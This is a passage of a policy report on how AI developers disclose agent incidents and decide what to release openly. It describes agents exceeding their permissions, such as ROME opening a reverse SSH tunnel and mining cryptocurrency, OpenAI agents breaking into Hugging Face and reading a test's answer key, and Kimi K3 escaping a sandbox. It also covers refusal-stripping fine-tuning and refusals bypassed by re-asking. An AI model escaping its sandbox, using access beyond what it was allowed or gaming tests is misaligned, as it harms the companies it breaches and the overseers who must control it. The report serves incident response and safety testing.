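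The table counts each delay from the event itself. A dash means that the accounts above don't give a date.

| Incident | Event | Developer discovered it | Affected party knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's tunnel and mining | Undated | Undated | — | 31 December 2025 or January 2026 |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 9 days | Within 5 days, through its own detection | 5 days from Hugging Face, 10 from OpenAI |
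| OpenAI agents on the wiki | 24 May 2026 | 28 days, if the June visitors were staff | In June, through a moderator | At least 100 days |
| OpenAI agents in the Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | — | 84 days | 103 days at most |
| OpenAI model's uploaded file | October 2025 | About 7 months | — | About 11 months |
| OpenAI model's chatbot query | 20 September 2026 | 15 minutes | — | 5 days |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April 2026 | — | — | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

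In the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, the people affected noticed before the developer told them. Most of the table's rows are about OpenAI, partly because it published dates, so the table doesn't reliably show which company has had the most incidents.

Outsiders can sometimes disclose incidents involving open-weight models. In August 2026 Frontier Security, an American firm, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government testing environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Moon (2026) explains in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* that the model had found loopholes in the sandbox that let it reach the internet. Because the weights were public, an evaluator could run the model and report what happened without Moonshot's cooperation. The evidence of a training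 incident, however, is in the developer's own logs. If Alibaba's team had not disclosed the tunnel, nobody could have discovered it by downloading ROME.

### What the law requires

Laws on AI incidents mostly apply to very large models, and ROME is far too small. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token. ROME has about 3 billion active parameters, and Alibaba trained the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens, so the base model took roughly 6.5 × 10²³ operations. The ROME team's 800 billion additional tokens added about 2%. The total is about a fifteenth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of the Californian one. (The team hasn't published the computation used in reinforcement learning, but it would have to be about fourteen times everything else combined to reach even the European threshold.)

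| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Is harm necessary? | Does training count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Usually | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of similar models | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Usually | Yes |
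| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | Yes, or a serious security breach under the code | Disputable before release |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators of any kind | 4 hours for an ordinary company | Yes, above set levels | Yes |

The California deadlines come from Counsel Stack's copy of the text of SB 53. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury resulting from stolen weights or a loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.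 Even if ROME had been much larger, its incident would probably have fallen outside the definition, since the team reports no injury and no deception. New York amended its act to bring it close to California's, so the answer there would be much the same.

According to The Next Web, the EU's code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If ROME had been large enough, its tunnel might have counted as a breach. But the Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, while the code calls for signatories to track serious incidents throughout a model's life. A developer could argue that the exemption covers an incident during training, and a regulator could reply that the incident became reportable once the developer released the model.

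China's rules are the most likely to have applied to ROME. Since 1 November 2025, the country's internet regulator has required network operators to report incidents that meet certain severity thresholds, such as a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The requirement applies whether a person or an agent caused the loss. At $2 per GPU-hour, mining would have had to occupy a thousand GPUs for about two weeks to cause that loss, which seems unlikely. The incident may also have happened before the requirement took effect. Without a date or an amount, outsiders can't tell whether Alibaba had a duty to report.

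Alibaba has reason to care about whom it tells first. In 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, and reported it to its maintainers. China's industry ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well.

These duties mostly inform officials, and someone deciding whether to download a model would learn little from them. European reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI, which signed the code, filed one for Hugging Face within five days. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must give the state legislature an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

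### Proposed norms

Security researchers have long used coordinated disclosure for software flaws. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix (90 days is a common limit) and then publishes. OpenAI's policy on flaws in other companies' products allows publication when this is essential to protect its users, third parties or the public, or when the law requires it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a similar system for AI models, with standard report forms, legal protection for outside researchers and a central body to pass reports to every developer whose models may have the same flaw.

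That system depends on an outsider who can threaten to publish. In a training incident, the developer both makes the model and finds the problem, so nobody else can set a deadline. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, OpenAI tries to set one for itself. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). Now any employee can flag an incident, and the company may publish a report before it has fully solved the problem.

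The framework has three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify outsiders, have no fixed deadline. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI has said the Hugging Face incident would have gone into this third track. The ROME incident probably would have too. The deadlines therefore apply to the incidents that matter least to other people. A better rule would require a short notice within days in every case, as Hugging Face managed, and leave the deadline open only for the full report.

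Public databases are another option. The AI Incident Database has collected cases since 2020, mostly from press reports, and newer trackers concentrate on agents. They help people find old cases, but they can't supply details that a developer never published. A tracker called Felony Bench listed seven incidents each for OpenAI and Anthropic and one for Meta in August 2026, according to StartupCafe's *Un model de inteligență artificială chinezesc a scăpat dintr-un mediu de testare*. Such counts can mislead because they depend on how hard each company looked for incidents and how much it published, as well as on how its models behaved.

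Aviation has a system for reporting incidents that nearly caused harm. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Pilots trust the system partly because NASA has no power to punish them.

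An AI version would suit incidents like the wiki, which caused no security breach or measurable injury and so fell outside the European categories. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a few companies that train the largest models. Readers would know which company had filed an anonymous report about a thousand agents sharing a message board. The system would work better for the smaller and more numerous groups that train agents with public software such as ROLL and ROCK. Few of these groups have lawyers or a press office to help with a public disclosure.

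### Reasons to say less

Disclosure can carry legal risk. OpenAI has faced a lawsuit over Hugging Face, according to Last Week in AI, and fifteen states demanded that it preserve evidence. The ROME team said its own mining incident created "clear legal and reputational exposure", as quoted by The Block. A lawyer might reasonably advise a team to leave a guessed cause out of an early notice, because a plaintiff can use the guess in court. The team can still give the time, the destination address and the steps it has taken, which the victim needs more than a theory about the cause.

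Details can also help attackers. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, and anyone who learned where to look before Hugging Face cancelled them could have used them too. Before publishing anything, Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, so the most valuable flaws in its account no longer worked for attackers who read it. The detailed account also helped defenders. Elastic, which sells security software, matched each stage of the attack to detection rules that its customers could switch on.

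Disclosing an incident can also hurt a developer's reputation. The ROME team volunteered its account, and two months later headlines portrayed ROME as a criminal. A company that had found the same traffic and kept quiet would have avoided that coverage. OpenAI warns in its reports that they describe individual cases and don't show how often misalignment occurs, but readers tend to count them anyway. Protection from penalties would help with regulators but wouldn't prevent bad headlines. A legal duty on every developer to disclose incidents would help more, because a report would no longer single out the company that made it.

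### When other people use the same training software

An embargo makes sense when a stranger could exploit a flaw before the maker has fixed it, which is mostly not the case with ROCK. If the agent got out because a sandbox had open internet access, the danger to other ROCK users comes from their own agents, and they can remove it with a firewall rule. Delaying disclosure would protect almost nobody and leave those users at risk. The exception is a flaw in ROCK that lets code break out of the sandbox, because a malicious user of a shared cluster could exploit it. The team should then withhold the exploit until it has a fix, but it can still tell everyone immediately to block outbound traffic.

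The team also didn't need to know the cause before warning people. A useful first notice would have given the ROCK version, the network settings, the destination addresses and the signs to look for in a firewall log. If the team suspected a malicious package or task, it should have named that first, because other groups build tasks from the same public repositories. Their replies would also have helped the team find the cause. If several groups had seen similar traffic while training unrelated models, the likely cause would be a shared task or package, whereas no such reports would point towards ROME's own training.

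Such a notice has to cover settings as well as software flaws. Many teams keep their sandboxes offline and supply packages from an internal server, which is usually sensible. OpenAI did this with Artifactory, and its agents turned the server into a message board and a route to the internet. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI said in a later update to its technical report that the message board hadn't involved exploiting any vulnerability. A company could therefore install all of JFrog's fixes for Artifactory and its agents could still leave each other messages on the server. To prevent this, the company has to stop sandboxes from writing to the package server, a step that wouldn't appear in a list of numbered vulnerabilities.

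## Choosing which parts to release

A developer can correct a mistaken disclosure, as Hugging Face did when it cleared Modal, but it can't undo a release of weights once other people have copies. The ROME team published its weights and most of its training software, but kept the training tasks, data and logs private. These parts help different people, and a developer can decide separately whether to release each one.

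### Degrees of openness

The most restrictive option is hosted access, in which the developer runs the model on its own servers and customers send it requests. The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that this oversight helped Anthropic discover that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts. A developer would probably not have seen this activity if the same people had been running its model on their own hardware.

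A staged release widens access over time. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version. Moonshot planned a much faster release for Kimi K3, offering it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and aiming to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days allowed only a preliminary test, but Moonshot could still have withheld the weights if the results had alarmed it.

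With vetted access, the developer gives approved users more access than others. OpenAI planned to limit the strongest cybersecurity features of its Astra model to a smaller group of testers, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). The developer has to decide who counts as a defender, and a company that applies during an attack may not get an answer in time.

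Publishing the weights ends all of these controls. It also has benefits that hosted access can't match. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, a model that no provider can change or discontinue, and safety research that needs the weights, including some of AISI's own.

How many people benefit depends partly on the model's size. Muse Spark Open, Meta's open-weight model released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, and Meta suggests running it on two Mac Studio computers with up to a terabyte of memory between them. ROME's 30 billion parameters take up about 15 gigabytes at four bits each, so a quantised copy fits on one good graphics card.

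| Part | Researcher | Business | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Can test behaviour, on a version the developer may change | Needs no hardware, but depends on the provider | Gets the strongest models, but filters may block security work | Faces filters, monitoring and bans |
| Vetted access | Can test features closed to the public | Has to apply | Can start fixing flaws early, if approved in time | Has to deceive the developer or hack an approved user |
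| Weights | Can study the model's internals and fine-tune it | Can keep its data private and customise the model | Can analyse an attack in-house | Can strip out safeguards and work unobserved |
| Training framework and sandbox manager | Can repeat the method on new tasks | Can train an agent for its own software | Can look for flaws in the sandbox before relying on it | Can train an agent for attacks, or look for ways out of the sandbox |
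| Tasks and tests | Can reproduce results | Saves the cost of building tasks | Can add safety checks and retrain | Can change the tests to reward harm |
| Training data and trajectories | Can trace a behaviour to its source | Can imitate a stronger agent cheaply | Can search for malicious examples | Can imitate the agent too, and look for leaked passwords |
| Incident logs | Can check the developer's explanation | Can judge whether to adopt the agent | Learns which signs to look for | Learns internal addresses, unless the developer removes them |

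The rows are ordered roughly from least to most open, but a developer can publish the later parts without the earlier ones. For example, it could publish incident logs while keeping the weights private, or release a task collection for other people's models.

### Why tasks and sandboxes matter more for agents

Someone who wants a chatbot to answer differently can write sample replies and fine-tune the model on them. This works less well for an agent, because its best next step depends on what the last command returned. To practise, the agent needs an environment that responds and a test that scores the result. Building these is expensive, and the ROME team kept only about one in thirty of its candidate tasks for reinforcement learning.

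Companies with far larger budgets also put effort into training environments. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that it used a more diverse set of them to train Muse Spark 1.2. Meta also trained the model together with Muse Code, its own agent framework. Someone who gets only the weights of such a model has to supply their own framework and environments, where the model may do worse.

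Released tasks let other people change what an agent learns. Take the earlier example in which an action raised the pass rate from 50% to 70% and the agent took it in 10% of attempts. Suppose the action is opening a connection to an outside server. Training then pushes the agent towards it by an average of 0.018 per attempt. Anyone with the task files can add a check that fails an attempt if the firewall records an unlisted connection. If the check catches a fraction *d* of such attempts, the average push becomes

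0.1 × 0.9 × (0.7 × (1 − *d*) − 0.5)

The push falls to zero when *d* is about 0.29, and with perfect detection it is −0.045. A check that catches only a third of the connections would therefore start to discourage them. (The agent might instead learn to make connections that the check misses, so the firewall log needs a human reader as well.)

An attacker can edit the same files to reward the connection. Tasks that involve hacking need even less editing, because a program that checks whether an exploit works can also supply the reward for training an agent to write exploits. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and read the test's answer key there, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A developer could reasonably publish its bug-fixing tasks and give its hacking tasks only to people it has vetted.

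### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

After reports that American officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft organised an open letter defending open weights, dated 24 July 2026, and much of the industry signed it. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies by 2 August, including NVIDIA, Amazon and, somewhat later, OpenAI. CBS News gives more than 70, which may be an earlier count.

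Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes three main arguments for open models. The first is that many people can inspect an open model, whereas closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The signatories compare this to open-source software and suggest that safety "may depend on giving more people the ability to test and strengthen the models". The second is that attackers already use advanced AI, so "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". The third, about competition, is that if a few companies control the best models, each company is a single point of failure and customers can't easily leave.

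The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". They think governments should respond with protections against demonstrated harms. They also want public investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, which most open releases leave out.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that his company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals or foreign armies. He wants tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those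 from universities and startups, would be exempt.

Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He didn't accept that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers, and he considered the reverse at least as likely. He thought testing before release should settle the matter.

The practical disagreement is mostly about timing. The signatories want restrictions to follow evidence of harm, and Amodei wants tests before anyone can do harm. His position is stronger for a weapon that could kill many people at its first use, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The signatories have a better case when the likely harms are small and frequent, because people can learn from early incidents. The two sides also make different assumptions about how much outsiders inspect a released model in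 practice.

Both sides have money at stake. The signatories include companies that sell the chips and cloud services used to run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei denies the accusation that he is protecting his business.

Their disagreement over distillation also affects the choice of which parts to release. The signatories call distillation a widely used technique and want the law to target only unlawful copying. Trajectories from a strong agent can be used directly for distillation, and some of ROME's training examples came from Claude. Publishing those examples would help researchers find out where ROME learned its habits, but would also let anyone train another agent to imitate Claude. This could be one reason to keep such data private, though the ROME team doesn't give a reason.

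### Full openness and graded release

Some advocates of openness think developers should release more than weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* says that weights have immediate value for adopters but "alone do not provide the access needed to use, study, share, and modify" an AI system. For example, nobody outside the ROME team can check whether the model's training examples contained tunnel commands.

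Even a willing developer may find it difficult to disclose all its data, because the data may contain private information or other people's copyrighted work. The Initiative's definition therefore doesn't always require the data itself. Mozilla supports this compromise, partly because a stricter rule would disqualify many otherwise open projects. Mozilla has also worked with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, on best practices for open training datasets.

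Advocates of graded release want the degree of openness to depend on evidence of safety. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that developers should open a model only when there is "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". They acknowledge that open-weight models haven't yet led to widespread catastrophic misuse, but warn against treating this as proof of safety, because a developer may not learn that a model is dangerous until after releasing it. They don't expect licences to help much. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but people allegedly still used them for Chinese military purposes.

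Graded release needs a shared standard, and Özcan and colleagues found none. One company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with little testing. To show that weights are safe, a developer also has to test versions with the safeguards removed, since other people will modify the version it releases.

These two positions are compatible. The Open Source Initiative focuses on how much a developer should publish, while Özcan and colleagues focus on when it is safe to publish. A government could require strict tests before release and still encourage developers to include data and code with the models that pass.

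### Marginal risk

Much of the debate depends on what a release is compared with. Marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. Suppose that open access to some harmful capability causes extra harm at a rate of *h* per month, and that another open-weight model will offer the same capability in *L* months anyway. The release then adds roughly

*h* × *L*

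For a model that is no more capable than existing open ones, *L* is close to zero. The benefits also depend on *L*, because without the release, researchers and defenders would have waited only *L* months for an equivalent model.

How long they would wait depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. The lag is longer for some skills. It was about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

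AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on a network of about 20 machines, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months, so open models have been catching up in this field.

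Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months on long agentic tasks. It also found that the length of task open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but this forecast is shaky because the measurements cover few open models. Public benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities if their developers train on similar tasks, as the drop in ROME's score on private terminal tasks suggests.

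These numbers measure how far open models are behind closed ones today, and an open model may not match the newest closed models in four months. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

Considering marginal risk often supports fewer restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". His argument is sound for tasks at which the models are equal, but it doesn't apply to the most advanced hacking. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading closed models there, although The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 had outperformed GLM-5.2.

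The comparison can also mislead if every developer relies on it. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models and no open model is as capable. If each expects the other to publish, each can set *L* at zero and conclude that its release adds no risk. Both then publish, and the capability becomes public months earlier than if both had waited. A developer can avoid this mistake by comparing its model only with models that people can already download.

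Another weakness of the formula is that it treats harm as building up steadily, whereas a single pandemic in the first month would make the remaining months irrelevant. For that kind of risk, even a short lag can justify holding back.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The best evidence that open weights help defenders comes from Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. Its security team first tried to analyse the logs with commercial closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. Hugging Face said the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

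The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Hugging Face says that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attacker data or stolen credentials left its systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the choice of a Chinese model got more attention than the attack.

Open weights let Hugging Face work without a closed provider's filters and keep logs full of working passwords in-house. A closed provider could easily match the first benefit by giving approved security teams an unfiltered version of its model. But a victim would still have to send the logs to the provider, which the victim may be unwilling or legally unable to do. The case also counts against the idea that closed models are safe by default, since the attackers were OpenAI's own closed models.

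But this is only one case, from a company whose business is hosting open models. Reading logs also takes less skill than carrying out the attack, so the case doesn't show that defenders need the weights of the most capable models. The same lack of filters would have helped an attacker. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused a few of the hacking tasks when AISI tested it, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

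AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable open model. This works only if closed models comply with defenders' requests. Hugging Face had access to closed models but still couldn't use them. Developers who cite the lag as a reason to keep weights closed should therefore approve security teams before an attack.

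Cost matters too. AISI estimated that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand attempts would cost $85,000 with Opus and about $1,200 with DeepSeek, though DeepSeek didn't get as far into the network. A company can also use the cheaper model to test its own network, but it has to fix every serious flaw it finds, while an attacker may need only one.

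Amodei expects attackers to have a much larger advantage in biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers in days, although many owners are slow to install it. The decision about what to release could therefore be different for a model that is good at hacking and one that is good at virology. AISI also cautions that its hacking results can't be used to draw conclusions about other fields. A developer would have to test each dangerous skill separately and base the decision on the worst result.

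### What developers do now

Mozilla's review of sixteen releases found that most developers that call a model open publish the weights but little of the training data. Even so, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights in August 2026, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production less often, which Mozilla blames more on poor tooling than on weak performance.

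Some companies release the weights of their weaker models and keep their best ones closed. Meta kept its first Muse Spark closed in April 2026, then released a small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August. In September it still hadn't decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. In October it announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and released Muse Spark Open three days later, according to AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, TechCentral.ie reported.

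This policy is close to graded release, though Meta sets the grades itself. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risks of the first Muse Spark acceptable for use within its own service, Meta AI. That judgement wouldn't automatically apply to published weights, because Meta can't monitor use on other people's computers. For Muse Spark Open, Meta added safety training and applied release criteria from its safety framework, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*.

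Meta also claims that Muse Spark Open outperforms its Chinese rivals in some cases. Having made that claim, Meta can't assume that its release adds no risk, at least for the skills in which its model leads. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* noted that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that a small number of companies shouldn't control advanced AI. But Meta, Google and OpenAI all signed the July letter while keeping their strongest models closed.

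A few developers publish training environments as well. Prime Intellect, an American startup, released INTELLECT-3 in November 2025 with its weights, training framework and reinforcement learning environments. NVIDIA released its Nemotron 3 models the following month, along with NeMo Gym, a library of training environments, and much of the training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. These developers released more than the ROME team did, which shows that withholding tasks and data isn't technically necessary.

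ROME's weights probably added little risk, since its base model was already public and at least one open-weight model did better on the private terminal tasks. The 2,000 reinforcement learning tasks would have added little either, if they were mostly ordinary programming work. The security traps are more sensitive, and the team could have shared them with vetted researchers. It could also have published the commands from the affected episodes after removing addresses and passwords. Researchers could then have checked whether the model wrote the tunnel command itself. The commands would have shown attackers how to open a reverse SSH tunnel, but the SSH manual already explains this.

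## Testing the model and building in safeguards before release

Developers of open-weight models have to find harmful behavior before release because they cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two cases and puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month.

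### What the test has to cover

Developers often test safety by sending a model harmful requests and reporting how many it refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that these tests cover only the released version. Since other people can retrain the model and switch off its filters, the developer also has to measure what an altered version could do.

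Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that harmless fine-tuning can do this, as can quantisation or merging with another model. Since many people will run a converted copy, the developer should test the common conversions too. CAISI, an American centre, used an 8-bit version of the model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) because Z.ai seems to serve that version. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the conversion hadn't made the model noticeably worse.

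Testing also has to allow for later improvements, because people will still be running today's weights in several years, with better agent frameworks and search tools than any tester has now. A little fine-tuning and longer reasoning can already raise a model well above its advertised scores, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer whose model tests just below its own danger limit should assume that somebody will raise the model's capabilities above it.

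Few developers test for any of this. Casper and his co-authors knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of hostile fine-tuning before release.

### Setting the limit first

Before seeing any test results, a developer should decide which results would stop the release, because a company with a finished model and a launch date can easily find reasons to move the limit. Most large developers have a written policy of this kind. Nearly all the published policies set limits for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

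Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it would give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. Testing this directly would mean helping a novice make a weapon, so OpenAI uses substitute tests and compares the model with human experts. In one test, the model has to find errors in laboratory procedures, and an expert at the 80th percentile gets 54% right. For another, biologists with doctorates wrote questions about 52 procedures that they had carried out themselves and that can't be found online. Twelve experts supplied the human scores for that test.

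A limit based only on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond those already available, can allow total risk to rise with each release. Suppose developers may publish any model that scores no more than three points above the best existing open model. After ten releases, the best open model could score 30 points higher without any release having broken the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

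An agent also needs a limit on how often it may exceed its permissions. The developer of a model like ROME could decide not to release it if it tries to open an unauthorised connection more than once in 1,000 ordinary tasks. Proving that a model meets such a limit takes many test runs.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) set out two questions for the release: whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

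To answer them, Wallace and colleagues acted as attackers. They assumed a technically skilled group that had millions of dollars' worth of computing time and its own harmful training data, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They applied OpenAI's best internal training methods to a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b. They first produced a version that refused almost nothing and answered general science questions as well as the original, then trained it further in each field.

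| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Public and private question sets, plus procedures in which another model had planted errors | 264 security puzzles |
| Tools | Web browser | Command line and web browser |
| Effect of the training | Large on many tests | Slight, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one of four internal tests, worse on the rest | Worse on every test |
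| Compared with open models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not tested |

OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below High in both fields, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better overall. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests and found the fine-tuned model about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an open model, when both could browse the web. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model hadn't reached High, and OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

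Refusal rates are a poor guide to what a model can do, as one of the biology results shows. The public gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon because it refused to answer. A developer looking only at that score would have concluded that the model was harmless in this respect, but the fine-tuned version scored higher than the human experts, whose baseline was about 20%.

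The hacking tests used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. Wallace and colleagues trained on the easier challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. They also tested models on five simulated networks, where every model scored zero without hints. Training on successful examples from a stronger model and letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps each added no more than four percentage points.

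An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. If the chance of success on one attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 1% and 367 attempts, this comes to about 97%. The average was expected to reach only 75%, so the model's chance must have been far below 1% on some challenges. Hundreds of attempts are practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer, but much less so for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

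The hacking result offers limited reassurance because the model mostly failed for general reasons: it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Developers train agents to overcome these weaknesses whether or not they care about hacking. By the summer of 2026, Britain's AISI was running open models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. The British and American simulations differ, so comparing the two results doesn't give a rate of progress, but the 2025 finding is not a reliable guide to an agent released today.

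Wallace and colleagues list other weaknesses. Their training sets were small, their agent framework was basic, and they didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out earlier, so a determined attacker might do better. On the other hand, they didn't give the rival open models the same hostile training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was. The risk of underestimating an attacker matters more for a developer deciding whether its model is safe in absolute terms.

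Most developers, including university groups, can't spend millions of dollars attacking their own model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model from Swiss public institutions, describes a cheaper approach. The developers removed the refusals from release candidates, had people hold long conversations with them about weapons scenarios, and compared the answers with what a quick web search would turn up. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland and the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus tested hacking ability separately and judged that none of their findings increased risk. This kind of test measures what a model already knows and misses what an attacker could add by training, but any developer can afford it, and it would have exposed the hidden answers in gpt-oss.

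### Testing how an agent behaves

A capability test establishes whether a model can break into a server. ROME's developers needed a conduct test, which establishes whether a model does so without being asked, because the mining and the tunnel appeared during ordinary tasks.

To test whether an agent stays within its permissions, the developer gives it normal work in a sealed sandbox and records every command it runs, using logging outside the sandbox. Some tasks should offer a forbidden shortcut, such as a password left in a file, but most should not, because the ROME agent misbehaved without provocation. The developer should count failed attempts as well as successful ones, because an agent that tries to open a tunnel and is blocked by a firewall has shown the same tendency as one that gets through.

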